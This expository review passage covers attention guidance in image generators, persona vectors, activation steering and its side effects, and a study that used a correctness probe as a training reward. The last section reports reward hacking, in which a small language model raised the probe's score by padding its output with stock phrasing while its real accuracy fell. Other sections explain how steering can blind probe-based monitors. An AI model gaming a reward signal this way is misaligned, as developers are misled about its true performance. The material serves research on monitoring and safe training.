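Endo generated pictures for 348 captions with outlines from real photographs. A segmentation model then outlined the objects in the generated pictures, and Endo compared these outlines with the requested ones by IoU. The last column gives the Fréchet distance, which measures how much the pictures as a group differ from real photographs, so lower is better.

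| Method | IoU with the requested outline | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Map replaced directly | 0.330 | 21.8 |
| Guidance, strength 0.01 | 0.329 | 23.0 |
| Guidance, strength 0.04 | 0.427 | 23.6 |
| Guidance, strength 0.08 | 0.457 | 24.9 |
| Guidance, strength 0.16 | 0.442 | 27.6 |

In the direct version, the program draws the requested outline into the map, so the two match perfectly while the replacement lasts. The objects in the pictures matched the outline with an IoU of only 0.330, so a reader who took the map as evidence of the object's location would often be badly wrong. Endo suggests that direct replacement works poorly because real attention varies from place to place and because different words in a phrase belong to different parts of an object.

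Guidance did better, but its maps are no longer independent evidence of where objects are, because the loss pushes attention inside the outline. The objects' positions therefore need a separate check. Doubling the guidance strength from 0.08 to 0.16, the highest setting, pushes attention harder toward the outline, but the objects did not follow the outline any better. IoU fell from 0.457 to 0.442, which could be chance because scores varied widely between pictures, but the Fréchet distance clearly worsened.

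*Detail++* (2025) uses a loss that controls the center of a word's attention, which can go wrong for hollow objects. For "a dog wearing a yellow hollow wreath", this loss drew the attention into the empty middle of the wreath, because the center of a ring is not on the ring. *Detail++* recommends turning the optimization off for such objects.

### Problems that start in the text

Kim and colleagues trace overlapping maps back to the vectors that the text encoder produces for the prompt. These vectors supply the keys for cross-attention, so words with similar vectors attract attention in similar places. Under some simplifying assumptions, such as normally distributed queries, they derived how similar the maps of two words will be:

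$$\cos(A_i,A_j)\approx e^{-d_{ij}^2/2}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two words' vectors, as measured by the cross-attention layer. At a distance of 0 the maps are identical, at 1 their similarity is 0.61, and at 2 it is 0.14. In Stable Diffusion, how similar two words' vectors were was related to how similar their maps were from the first denoising step, though the relation weakened later.

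In "a black car and a white clock", the maps for "black" and "car" should overlap, while those for "car" and "clock" should not. But Kim and colleagues found that the text encoder's vectors are no more similar for words that belong together than for words that don't. The encoder's self-attention does reflect which words belong together, as "clock" attends more to "white" than to "black". Little of this information reaches the vectors, probably because the encoder gives the opening marker about 20 times as much attention as other tokens.

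Tong and colleagues found a related problem in how the text encoder handles word order. In "rusty tracks with an old train", the attention from "train" to "tracks" was 1.11 times its attention to itself, and the model drew no train. With the order reversed to "an old train with rusty tracks", the attention from "tracks" to "train" was only 0.57 times its attention to itself, and the model drew both objects. They therefore fine-tuned the text encoder's self-attention and left the image network unchanged.

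Kim and colleagues kept the encoder unchanged and used a guidance method, T-SAM, which adjusts the latent until the similarities between the word maps match the encoder's self-attention. They object that earlier methods need outside information about the prompt. Attend-and-Excite needs someone to choose the words, and another method relies on a grammar parser and does nothing if the parser finds no relation. T-SAM needs neither, so they could test it on 4,000 varied prompts. A question-answering model checked the pictures against questions about each prompt, and the share of correct answers was 0.79 for Stable Diffusion, 0.80 for the parser method and 0.83 for T-SAM.

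On the simpler prompts, T-SAM was about as good as CONFORM, a guidance method in which the user groups the words by hand. When 22 people compared pictures from the two methods, 72.7 percent of the comparisons were ties. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that T-SAM still has trouble with the number of objects.

### Guidance in transformers

Attend-and-Excite reads the 16 × 16 maps because earlier work found that they carry the most semantic information. *Towards Transformer-Based Aligned Generation with Self-Coherence Guidance* (Wang, Lin and colleagues) argues that this choice does not carry over to transformers. It studies PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer that still has separate cross-attention. All of PixArt-α's layers work at the same resolution, and information about objects is spread more evenly over them, so no set of maps is an obvious choice for the loss. *Fine-Grained Perturbation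 Guidance via Attention Head Selection* (Ahn, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about Stable Diffusion 3 and selects individual heads instead of layers.

Wang and colleagues applied CONFORM to both kinds of model. On Stable Diffusion, it raised the match between captions and prompts from 0.771 to 0.824, but on PixArt-α only from 0.807 to 0.814. Some objects came out incomplete or malformed. For "a purple bowl and a black bench", PixArt-α drew one bowl and one bench without CONFORM, but added a second bowl with it.

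T-SAM, which also uses guidance through the latent, gave similarly small gains on PixArt-α, although Kim and colleagues describe it as effective there. The caption match rose from 0.81 to 0.82 on prompts with two objects and from 0.85 to 0.86 on prompts with an animal and an object. When 25 people compared the pictures, they preferred T-SAM's in 25.0 percent of cases and the original model's in 18.7 percent, with ties in the rest.

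Wang and colleagues' alternative, self-coherence guidance, edits the attention weights directly. For "a blue balloon and an orange bench", it uses the map for "bench" from the previous step to find the bench, and then multiplies the weights of "orange" by 4 in that area. A question-answering model scored how well colors and styles matched the right things:

| Method | Colors of objects | Colors of parts | Styles |
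|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.293 | 0.398 | 0.676 |
| CONFORM on Stable Diffusion | 0.667 | 0.522 | 0.498 |
| Self-coherence guidance on PixArt-α | 0.679 | 0.623 | 0.799 |

Self-coherence guidance improved PixArt-α a great deal. It was barely ahead of CONFORM on the colors of objects, but in a study with 50 people it received 81 percent of the votes and CONFORM received 13.2 percent. The two methods used different image generators, so some of the preference may be for PixArt-α's pictures in general.

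As with other overwritten maps, a bright patch for "orange" on the bench is then no evidence that the bench is orange. The map for "bench" is more informative because the program reads the map's weights without changing them. A reader could still compare it with a bench that a detector finds in the picture.

### Pushing a signal that an object is missing

Because words in FLUX.1 also attend to the image, a word's vectors can carry information about whether its object has appeared. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, trained one probe per attention head to detect this from the word's keys. The best probe was 91.0 percent accurate, and 300 of the 1,368 probes exceeded 80 percent. Early in a run, the probes classify every object as missing. Their estimates that an object is present then rise for objects that appear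 in the finished picture and stay much lower for the others.

Baek and colleagues steered the keys toward "missing" rather than "present". During the early steps, they shifted the word's key in that direction by five times its normal spread in the 300 best heads. More objects then appeared. FLUX.1's score on GenEval-style prompts rose from 0.81 to 0.92 with two objects and from 0.18 to 0.40 with six. Baek and colleagues suggest that the model responds to a stronger sign of omission by generating the object. On a set of more general prompts, the score barely changed, from 0.3069 to 0.3083, but two competing methods also scored within that range.

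Besides removing the variation, this kind of steering would push a probe that reads the shifted keys toward "missing" even as the object takes shape, because the program has just added that direction to the keys. Someone who used the probe to decide which pictures to discard could throw away the ones the steering had fixed. The program shifts the keys only in the early steps, and the network computes new keys at every step, so the probe might become useful again later in the run.

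## One direction used to monitor and steer a model's character: persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors let developers monitor and steer a language model using the same signal, taken from its activations instead of its attention. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues linked each of several character traits, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), to a single direction in the model's activations. How far the activations lie along that direction indicates how strongly the model expresses the trait, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the trait.

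### Building the direction

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure:

1. Write one instruction that calls for the trait and one that calls for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both instructions.
3. Have a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and keep only the answers that pass on both.
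4. Average the activations at one layer over all the words of the remaining answers, separately for the two instructions.
5. Subtract one average from the other.

$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 5) for sycophantic answers and (2, 1) for honest ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projection $h\cdot v$ measures the trait in a new activation $h$. It is 7 for the average sycophantic answer and 2 for the average honest one.

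A trait can have more than one usable direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built vectors from saved versions of OLMo-3, the earliest taken after 0.22 percent of pretraining. The early vectors steered the finished model, although their cosine similarity to the direction at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3.

### What the projection predicts before steering

*Neural Transparency* (2025) compared projections with system prompts written to express a trait at one of five levels. The level explained 73 to 90 percent of the variance in the projections for traits such as empathy, formality and toxicity, about 56 percent for sycophancy, and 34 percent for hallucination. These figures measure how well the projection tracks the trait level set in the prompt, which may differ from the level in the model's output.

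In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested whether a related direction, which runs from the average of many role-played characters to the model's default assistant character, predicts later behavior. They had models play a role in one turn, measured the projection onto this direction, and then asked harmful questions in the next turn. The correlation between the projection and the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounted for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in that rate. Models close to the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The projection was less informative farther from that end. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

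Projections can also show how fine-tuning has changed a model. Training on narrow but harmful material, such as risky financial advice, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how far four models moved along seven trait directions during such training, and predicted the rate of harmful answers from these shifts. On datasets not used for calibration, their monitors missed about 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged about 5 of 251 safe ones. A persona vector for "evil" was a strong signal by itself but performed worse than the seven directions together.

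Measuring how far a model has shifted along one direction can miss large differences in behavior. Two fine-tuned Llama models had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave harmful answers 4.0 percent of the time and the other 29.2 percent.

### Steering while the model writes or while it trains

The simplest way to suppress a trait is to subtract its vector from the activations while the model writes. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Because the added vector already shifts the activations toward the trait, training needs to move the model less in that direction. Suppose the training answers require a projection of 7 onto the vector and the model's own projection is 2. Ordinary training has to raise the model's projection by 5. If steering adds 4, training only has to raise it by 1, which leaves the model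 at 3 once steering stops. This example is simplified, because real training can also change the model in other directions.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two methods on a model that was learning 1,000 new facts. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from about 6 to 93 percent but also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the hallucination vector while the model generated text brought hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37 percent. Preventative steering achieved the same reduction with 79 percent accuracy. It also preserved the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while subtraction lowered it.

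Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) obtained weaker suppression in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait scores to 89–100 percent. The table shows, in percentages, the trait scores that remained under the strongest preventative steering and how often the models trained on hallucinated answers complied with harmful requests.

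| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9 | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4 | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

Steering against hallucination changed how often the models refused harmful requests much more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusals came at steering strengths where the hallucination score was still above 96 percent. It would not have shown up on MMLU, where scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths. This side effect made the models safer, but steering Llama against sycophancy raised harmful compliance on the same test from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

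How well steering works also depends on the prompts used to build the vector. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani and colleagues almost eliminated sycophancy in a small Gemma model with a vector built from prompts that resembled the training task. A vector built from less similar prompts worked less well than adding an instruction to the training prompts.

### Reading an activation after adding to it

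A developer who has subtracted the sycophancy vector may want to use the projection to check whether this worked. At the layer where the program makes the change, it can't show this. For any linear probe with weights $w$, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation $h$ gives the score

$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v)=w\cdot h+\alpha\,(w\cdot v)$$

The last term depends only on the probe, the vector and the steering strength. In the two-number example, $w$ and $v$ are both (0.6, 0.8), so $w\cdot v$ is 1. With $\alpha=-6$, the probe's reading of a sycophantic activation drops from 7 to 1, which is below the honest average of 2. This drop happens before the next layer runs, so it is 6 whether the model goes on to flatter the user or correct them, and an alarm set at 4.5 would not go off in either case.

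A separately trained probe at the same layer has the same problem. Its score would drop by 3.6 if its weights were (1, 0), and would not change if they were (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the vector.

The developer can subtract the known term to recover $w\cdot h$. If the program steers only one layer, the layers below it compute $h$ exactly as they would in an unsteered model given the same words. The corrected score can therefore reflect flattery the model has already written, but not the steering's effect on the next word. The correction is more complicated if the program steers every layer, as Chen and Arditi did.

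Adding a constant at least preserves the differences between answers. Attend-and-Excite, by contrast, pushed all the attention peaks up to a similar height. Activation capping, the steering method in *The Assistant Axis*, also removes differences. It raises any projection below a minimum $\tau$ to that minimum:

$$h' = h-v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $v$ has length 1. If $\tau$ is 6, projections of 2 and 5 both become 6, while 8 stays the same. An alarm for projections below 6 can no longer go off in a capped layer. Lu and colleagues judged the method by the models' answers instead. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that assign a harmful character, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

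The text can also change while the added vector stays the same. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward irrelevant topics by adding the same vector to every word throughout each answer. Asked about probability, Llama 3.3 70B began by writing about human body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to the question. It at least partly recovered this way in 3.8 percent of its answers.

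### Checking the text and later layers

The most direct check is to have people or a separate model judge the text. A judge is not fully independent if it also filtered the answers used to build the vector, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their judge's scores with those of people and of another model.

Later layers are informative too, because the layers in between can strengthen the added vector or cancel it. In *Stories in Space* (2026), for example, steering a model's judgement of a story's happiness at one layer changed the probe's reading at that layer, but the effect disappeared a few layers later and the model's behavior did not change. When eight neighboring layers were steered, the effect lasted until the output.

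A changed reading in a later layer still doesn't guarantee a matching change in the text. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviors in each of three models and had a separate model score the text for 67 behaviors. They also used probes to read the activations four or five layers after the steered one. These probes recognized behaviors fairly well in unsteered text, with an AUROC of at least 0.76 in most situations. But the rank correlation between the changes the probes detected and the changes in the text was only 0.27 to 0.45. Repeating the text measurements on different prompts gave correlations of 0.79 to 0.91, so noise in the text scores explains little of the gap.

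Weights can also be misleading when a developer writes a steering direction permanently into the model. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes 20 runs in which further training reversed less than 1 percent of the written-in change, yet some models largely returned to their old behavior.

### Side effects of strong or repeated steering

Ong and colleagues found that steering one behavior changed about 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Similarity between vectors predicted these side effects poorly, explaining at most 23 percent of the variation. Because the similarity of two vectors is the same in either order, it also can't capture asymmetric effects. For example, steering a Gemma model toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often,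 but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Side effects generally grow with steering strength. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, measuring fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety as well as the intended effect. Any activation steering method that had a stronger intended effect than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects.

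Some of the damage may come from changes in attention. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that steering can shift attention away from the words a task depends on, and that this happens more often as steering strength increases. A persona vector can thus affect attention much as a boosted instruction does when it draws weight away from the rest of the prompt.

A trained method can also steer better than the difference between two averages. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared methods on the persona vector traits at a strength that kept coherence at 80. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference of averages reached a trait score of 49.8, while a method that learned its direction through training and varied the strength from word to word reached 99.1.

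Steering can also do more damage as a conversation goes on, because the model keeps attending to activations that steering has already changed. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this over 20 turns with Qwen3 8B. With a standard method that adds a difference between average activations, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended topic fell from 36 to 10 percent as the model began to repeat itself. With a system prompt instead, the share fell from 91 to 71 percent.

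Steering less often can avoid the buildup. *VERS* (2026) describes a method that removes expressions of doubt and acts only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. It still removed at least 99 percent of the detected doubt at the fiftieth paragraph, and the changed activations had very little effect on the words that followed.

### Choosing layers in an image generator

Probes can also help researchers choose where to steer. The prompt "a photo of a person" doesn't specify the person's gender, age or race, so Stable Diffusion fills them in. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) used probes to find the layers whose activations best predict what the model will fill in.

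They generated pictures from prompts that left the detail open and used a separate classifier to label each finished picture. They then trained a probe for every layer and denoising step to predict the label from the average activation. Probes after self-attention were substantially more accurate than probes after cross-attention. This makes sense because the prompt contains no information about the missing detail, so the detail has to develop from the noise.

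Zaleska and colleagues steered two to four of the best self-attention layers along the probes' weights. They did not steer the first 15 steps because the probes were less accurate there. For each batch of pictures, the program picked a target at random, such as "woman" or "man", so the pictures should be evenly mixed if they follow the steering. The table shows how far the mix in the finished pictures, according to an image classifier, was from the desired mix. For gender, 90 percent men and 10 percent women would be 0.57 from an even split.

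| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering worked better in self-attention than in cross-attention for all three attributes, as measured by the classifier from the images alone. But fine-tuning self-attention worked better than fine-tuning cross-attention only for gender, so steering results don't always show where fine-tuning will work best.

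Zaleska and colleagues also steered pictures of "the USA president" toward Barack Obama in the larger Stable Diffusion XL, which has 70 self-attention layers. Steering the 20 layers with the best probes changed 83 percent of the pictures as intended, compared with 51 percent for 20 random layers and 91 percent for all layers. Steering all layers altered the rest of the picture most. Similarity to the original was 0.779, compared with 0.893 for the selected layers and 0.932 for the random layers, perhaps because steering the random layers had less effect. The supplement to *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* includes similar results for FLUX, where steering ten selected layers raised the share of women from 61 to 98 percent. It also shows that steering too strongly causes visible defects.

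A direction or layer that works well for probing doesn't always work well for steering. A correctness probe in a small language model predicted correct answers, but steering with it didn't move the model toward them. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), adding an emotion direction to Qwen2.5-Omni at the layer where a probe detected emotion best had no more effect than adding a random direction. Steering several middle and later layers was about 26 times as effective.

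## A correctness probe used as a reward in a small language model

Developers can also use a probe's score as a training reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, tested a single probe as a reader, as a steering direction and as a reward. Their study is a Stanford course project that cost about $265 in computing. It covers one arithmetic task and mostly one very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and only two training runs used the probe as the sole reward. An advantage of the task is that a program can check every answer exactly.

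### A probe for correct equations

In Countdown, the model gets three or four numbers and must combine them into an equation that reaches a target, using each number once. For example, given 97, 11 and 46, it can make 62 as 97 − 46 + 11. A program called the verifier checks the answer and gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if it finds no readable answer. The verifier is an independent check whenever training or steering relies on the probe.

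Yeung and Ramaswamy started from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned on worked solutions. They trained it for 100 more steps with the verifier's score as the reward, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 29.0 to 55.0 percent. Their linear probe uses the layer 16 activations at the marker where the reasoning ends to predict whether the answer that follows will be correct.

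On 406 problems not used in the reward training, the probe's AUROC was 0.904 for the fine-tuned model and 0.980 for the verifier-trained one. Probes at random positions in the reasoning reached 0.562. By the end of its reasoning, the model has probably written out an equation and tried it, so the probe may be detecting whether finished work is correct more than predicting an answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had already used probes to read correctness from reasoning models' activations in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025).

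Reading the probe was useful for choosing among answers and for deciding when to answer. When the verifier-trained model wrote 16 answers per problem and the program kept the one with the highest probe score, accuracy rose from 54.9 to 67.0 percent. Sampling until an answer scored at least 0.95 gave 67.5 percent accuracy with an average of 6.3 answers per problem. When the program answered only if the score was above 0.86, it answered about half the problems and got 98 percent of those right. A version with 1.5 billion parameters gave similar results, with an AUROC of 0.974 and a gain of 8.6 points from choosing among 16 answers. *HSRM* (2026) applies the same idea with a small network that reads the activations at the end of each reasoning step.

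### Steering toward "correct"

Yeung and Ramaswamy then added the probe's direction to the activation at the end of the reasoning and let the model write its answer. At strength 1, the added vector was as long as an average activation. Across three strengths, accuracy was 7.2 points lower, 2.1 points higher and 3.1 points lower than with a random direction of the same length.

Each condition had only 97 cases, so the standard error of a difference between two conditions is about 7 points. The test rules out a large effect but not a moderate one. A null result would also make sense if the direction represents whether an equation the model has already written is correct. Adding the direction raises the probe's reading by construction, but it doesn't fix the equation.

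### How a policy gradient uses a probe score

In reinforcement learning, the model in training is called the policy. It writes several answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes answer $y$, including its reasoning, the expected reward is $J=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)$. The gradient of $\pi$ equals $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, so

$$\nabla J=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

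The program can use the policy gradient to estimate this sum from a sample of answers. For each answer, it computes the parameter change that would make that answer more probable and multiplies the change by the reward.

Yeung and Ramaswamy used a version called RLOO, which *Back to Basics* (2024) describes for language models. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other $G-1$ answers to the same problem:

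$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the whole answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. The table shows four invented answers to one problem, two of them in a polished style that the probe scores highly.

| Invented answer | Probe score | Verifier score | $A_i$ with probe as reward | $A_i$ with verifier as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, polished | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.47 | −0.60 |
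| Correct, polished | 0.8 | 1 | +0.33 | +0.60 |
| Correct, terse | 0.3 | 1 | −0.33 | +0.60 |
| Wrong, terse | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.47 | −0.60 |

When the probe is the reward, the update raises the probability of a wrong answer the most and makes one of the correct answers less likely. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 would seldom rank a group this badly at first, but that AUROC was measured on answers the model wrote before the probe became the reward. Each update makes high-scoring wrong answers more common, so the model produces more of the kind of text that the probe scores incorrectly.

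No gradient passes through the probe. The program treats rewards as constants, as *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) states for its own version of RLOO, so the update would be the same if a person typed in each score. Attend-and-Excite, by contrast, follows a gradient back through the network that computes the attention map. Yeung and Ramaswamy blame their failures on the policy's "gradient access" to the probe, but the policy never literally had such access. The failures could occur without it because the probe's scores determined which answers became more likely.

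### Higher probe scores and fewer correct answers

In both runs, the reward was the probe's estimate of whether the answer would be correct. One run started from the verifier-trained model and the other from the fine-tuned model. The program recorded the verifier's scores without using them in the updates.

| Step | Probe, from verifier-trained | Verifier, from verifier-trained | Probe, from fine-tuned | Verifier, from fine-tuned |
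|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

The verifier-trained model held its accuracy for about 30 steps before it collapsed, while the fine-tuned model got worse almost immediately. Yeung and Ramaswamy relate this difference to the probe's training data, which came from the verifier-trained model.

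The reported losses of 25 and 22 points come from different measurements. The first is the drop in the verifier's average score during training, from 0.572 to 0.321, which understates the damage because wrong answers still earn 0.1. On new problems, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell by 31 points in the first run, from 55.0 to 23.6 percent, and by 22 points in the second, from 29.0 to 7.3 percent.

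To find out what the second run had learned, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock wording, such as "let me", "step by step" and "therefore". The verifier-trained model used an average of 2.0 kinds per output, and the probe-trained model used 4.3. The share of outputs with at least three kinds rose from 15 to 100 percent. In the verifier-trained model, the count correlated with correctness at 0.32, so the probe could have picked up the style along with the correct answers. In the probe-trained model, the correlation was 0.03.

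One such output introduces a step-by-step analysis and then gives (97 − 11) − (46 − 97) for the target 62. The expression uses 97 twice and equals 137.

The counts fit the explanation that the policy exploited style, but they don't prove it. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not test how adding or removing the phrases in an otherwise unchanged output would change the probe's score. They also report the counts only for the second run. In the first run, the policy reached the same probe score with a different habit, writing several answers in a row. They suggest fitting a probe to solutions rewritten in neutral prose, which would remove the link between style and correctness, but did not try it.

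The probe's scores now average 0.99, which also leaves little room for them to differ between right and wrong answers. Attend-and-Excite flattened its attention peaks in much the same way, but in that case the images improved.

A probe can become less accurate even when its output is not used as the reward. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a probe while a model trained on a coding reward. The original probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. Yeung and Ramaswamy saw a smaller decline during training with the verifier, where a probe fitted to the fine-tuned model still had an AUROC of 0.953 on the verifier-trained model.

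### Whether the direction became causal

Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training on the probe's score changed the probe's direction from one that only predicts correctness into one that partly controls it. They repeated the steering test on the model from the first probe-reward run. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after that run.

| Strength | Before: probe direction | Before: random direction | After: probe direction | After: random direction |
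|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.7 | 57.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 25.3 | 21.1 |
| 1 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 22.7 |

The claim rests on the difference of 8.3 points at strength 1, which Yeung and Ramaswamy call "materially outside" the earlier range of −7 to +2 points. But that range only spans the three differences they observed in the first test and is not a confidence interval. One of those differences, −7 points, was almost as large as the new one, in the opposite direction.

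The paper doesn't state the sample size for the second test. It describes the test as identical to the first, which would mean 97 cases. The 8.3-point difference would then be about 1.4 standard errors, treating the two conditions as independent. The printed percentages fit 194 outcomes better, perhaps two answers per case, which would make the difference about 2.0 standard errors. It is also the largest of three differences, and at strength 2 the random direction did better by 5.2 points.

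Showing that the direction *became* causal requires comparing the two tests. At strength 1, the probe direction's advantage over the random direction grew from 2.1 to 8.3 points, an increase of less than one standard error with either sample size. Most of the 8.3-point gap comes from the random direction, which lowered accuracy by 6.7 points compared with no steering, while the probe's direction raised it by only 1.6 points.

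As a control, Yeung and Ramaswamy steered the same model along another direction that had predicted correctness but was not used as the reward. At strength 1, accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with a random direction. They conclude that the change is specific to the rewarded direction. However, the two results differ by 9.8 points, which is only about 1.6 standard errors even with 194 outcomes per condition. The same model's accuracy without steering was 23.7 percent in one test and 27.8 percent in the other, and this 4.1-point difference gives an idea of the noise.

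Policy gradients also give little reason to expect the effect. The updates made certain texts more probable but did not directly reward a link between this direction and correct arithmetic. If training did link the direction to something, the rewarded style is more likely, but the steering tests measured only accuracy. The claim could still be true, and a test with several hundred cases and many random directions could settle it.

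### Designs that keep the verifier

Yeung and Ramaswamy propose three safer ways to use the probe in training. They ran two, both starting from the fine-tuned model, and argued for the third without running it.

The first multiplies the probe's score by the verifier's. A wrong answer can then earn at most 0.1, however much the probe favors it. The third design keeps the verifier's score as the reward and uses the probe only for the amount that RLOO subtracts, called the baseline. These are the values of $A_i$ for the four invented answers under each design:

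| Invented answer | Probe × verifier | Probe as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, polished | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| Correct, polished | +0.66 | +0.53 |
| Correct, terse | 0.00 | +0.37 |
| Wrong, terse | −0.38 | −0.57 |

Multiplication makes both wrong answers less probable, but it still favors style among the correct ones, since it doesn't push the probability of the terse correct answer up or down. The collapse did not occur in the actual run, where first answers were 61.1 percent accurate, compared with 58.3 percent for ordinary training with the verifier. Yeung and Ramaswamy don't claim this as an improvement, because the difference is not significant when they count one answer per problem ($p\approx0.18$).

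*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a similar fix. It describes a run that added separate rewards for good behavior to the reward for a correct answer. The total reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the remedy was to give the behavioral rewards only when the answer was correct.

In the second design, the model writes eight outputs per problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores count in the update. The verifier still sets their rewards. First-answer accuracy was 59.8 percent, again not a significant gain. Yeung and Ramaswamy put more weight on the drop in the average number of answers per output, from 1.83 to 0.91, which they interpret as the policy learning to commit early and get the answer right.

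That interpretation is doubtful. An average of 0.91 answers per output means at least 9 percent of outputs contained no answer. The paper's appendix attributes the repeated answers to a mismatch in how the evaluation detected the end of an output. During training, the program cut off every output after its first answer, so the selection could not have directly favored outputs with fewer answers.

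The argument for the third design is mathematical. If the baseline $b$ for an answer doesn't depend on that answer, its expected contribution to the gradient is zero:

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Yeung and Ramaswamy compute each answer's baseline from the probe scores of the other answers, which keeps the baseline independent of the answer it is applied to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same reason for leaving an answer out of its own average in ordinary RLOO. A poor probe would then make the updates noisier without changing their average. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) adds the condition that the answers must come from the current policy. The argument may fail if the program reuses answers from an earlier version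 of the policy without correcting for the difference.

Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this design but did not run a comparison. They expect it to lead to the same policy as ordinary RLOO, so its only possible benefit is steadier training.

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tested a reward filter on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe detects reasoning that continues after the model could already have given the correct answer. If an output's average probe score reaches a threshold, it gets no reward, even when the answer is correct. The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the same text, not those of the policy itself, so the policy can change the score only by writing something different.

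On programming problems, the share of outputs that the probe flagged fell from 26.7 to 7.6 percent. Because the probe had shaped the training, Parekh and Goyal also used a separate language model as a judge, without showing it the probe's scores. This judge rated 73 percent of the filtered model's outputs as faithful, compared with 49 percent of the unfiltered model's. In side-by-side comparisons, another judge found the unfiltered model's output more padded in 57 percent of pairs, a much smaller advantage for the filtered model.

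After training, the frozen probe still separated padded from unpadded outputs with an AUROC of 1.000 on fresh labels, which is surprisingly high given that it had reached 0.928 on held-out data. The final model solved 18.3 percent of the problems with the filter and 21.4 percent without it, a difference of four problems out of 131. Parekh and Goyal trained each version once.

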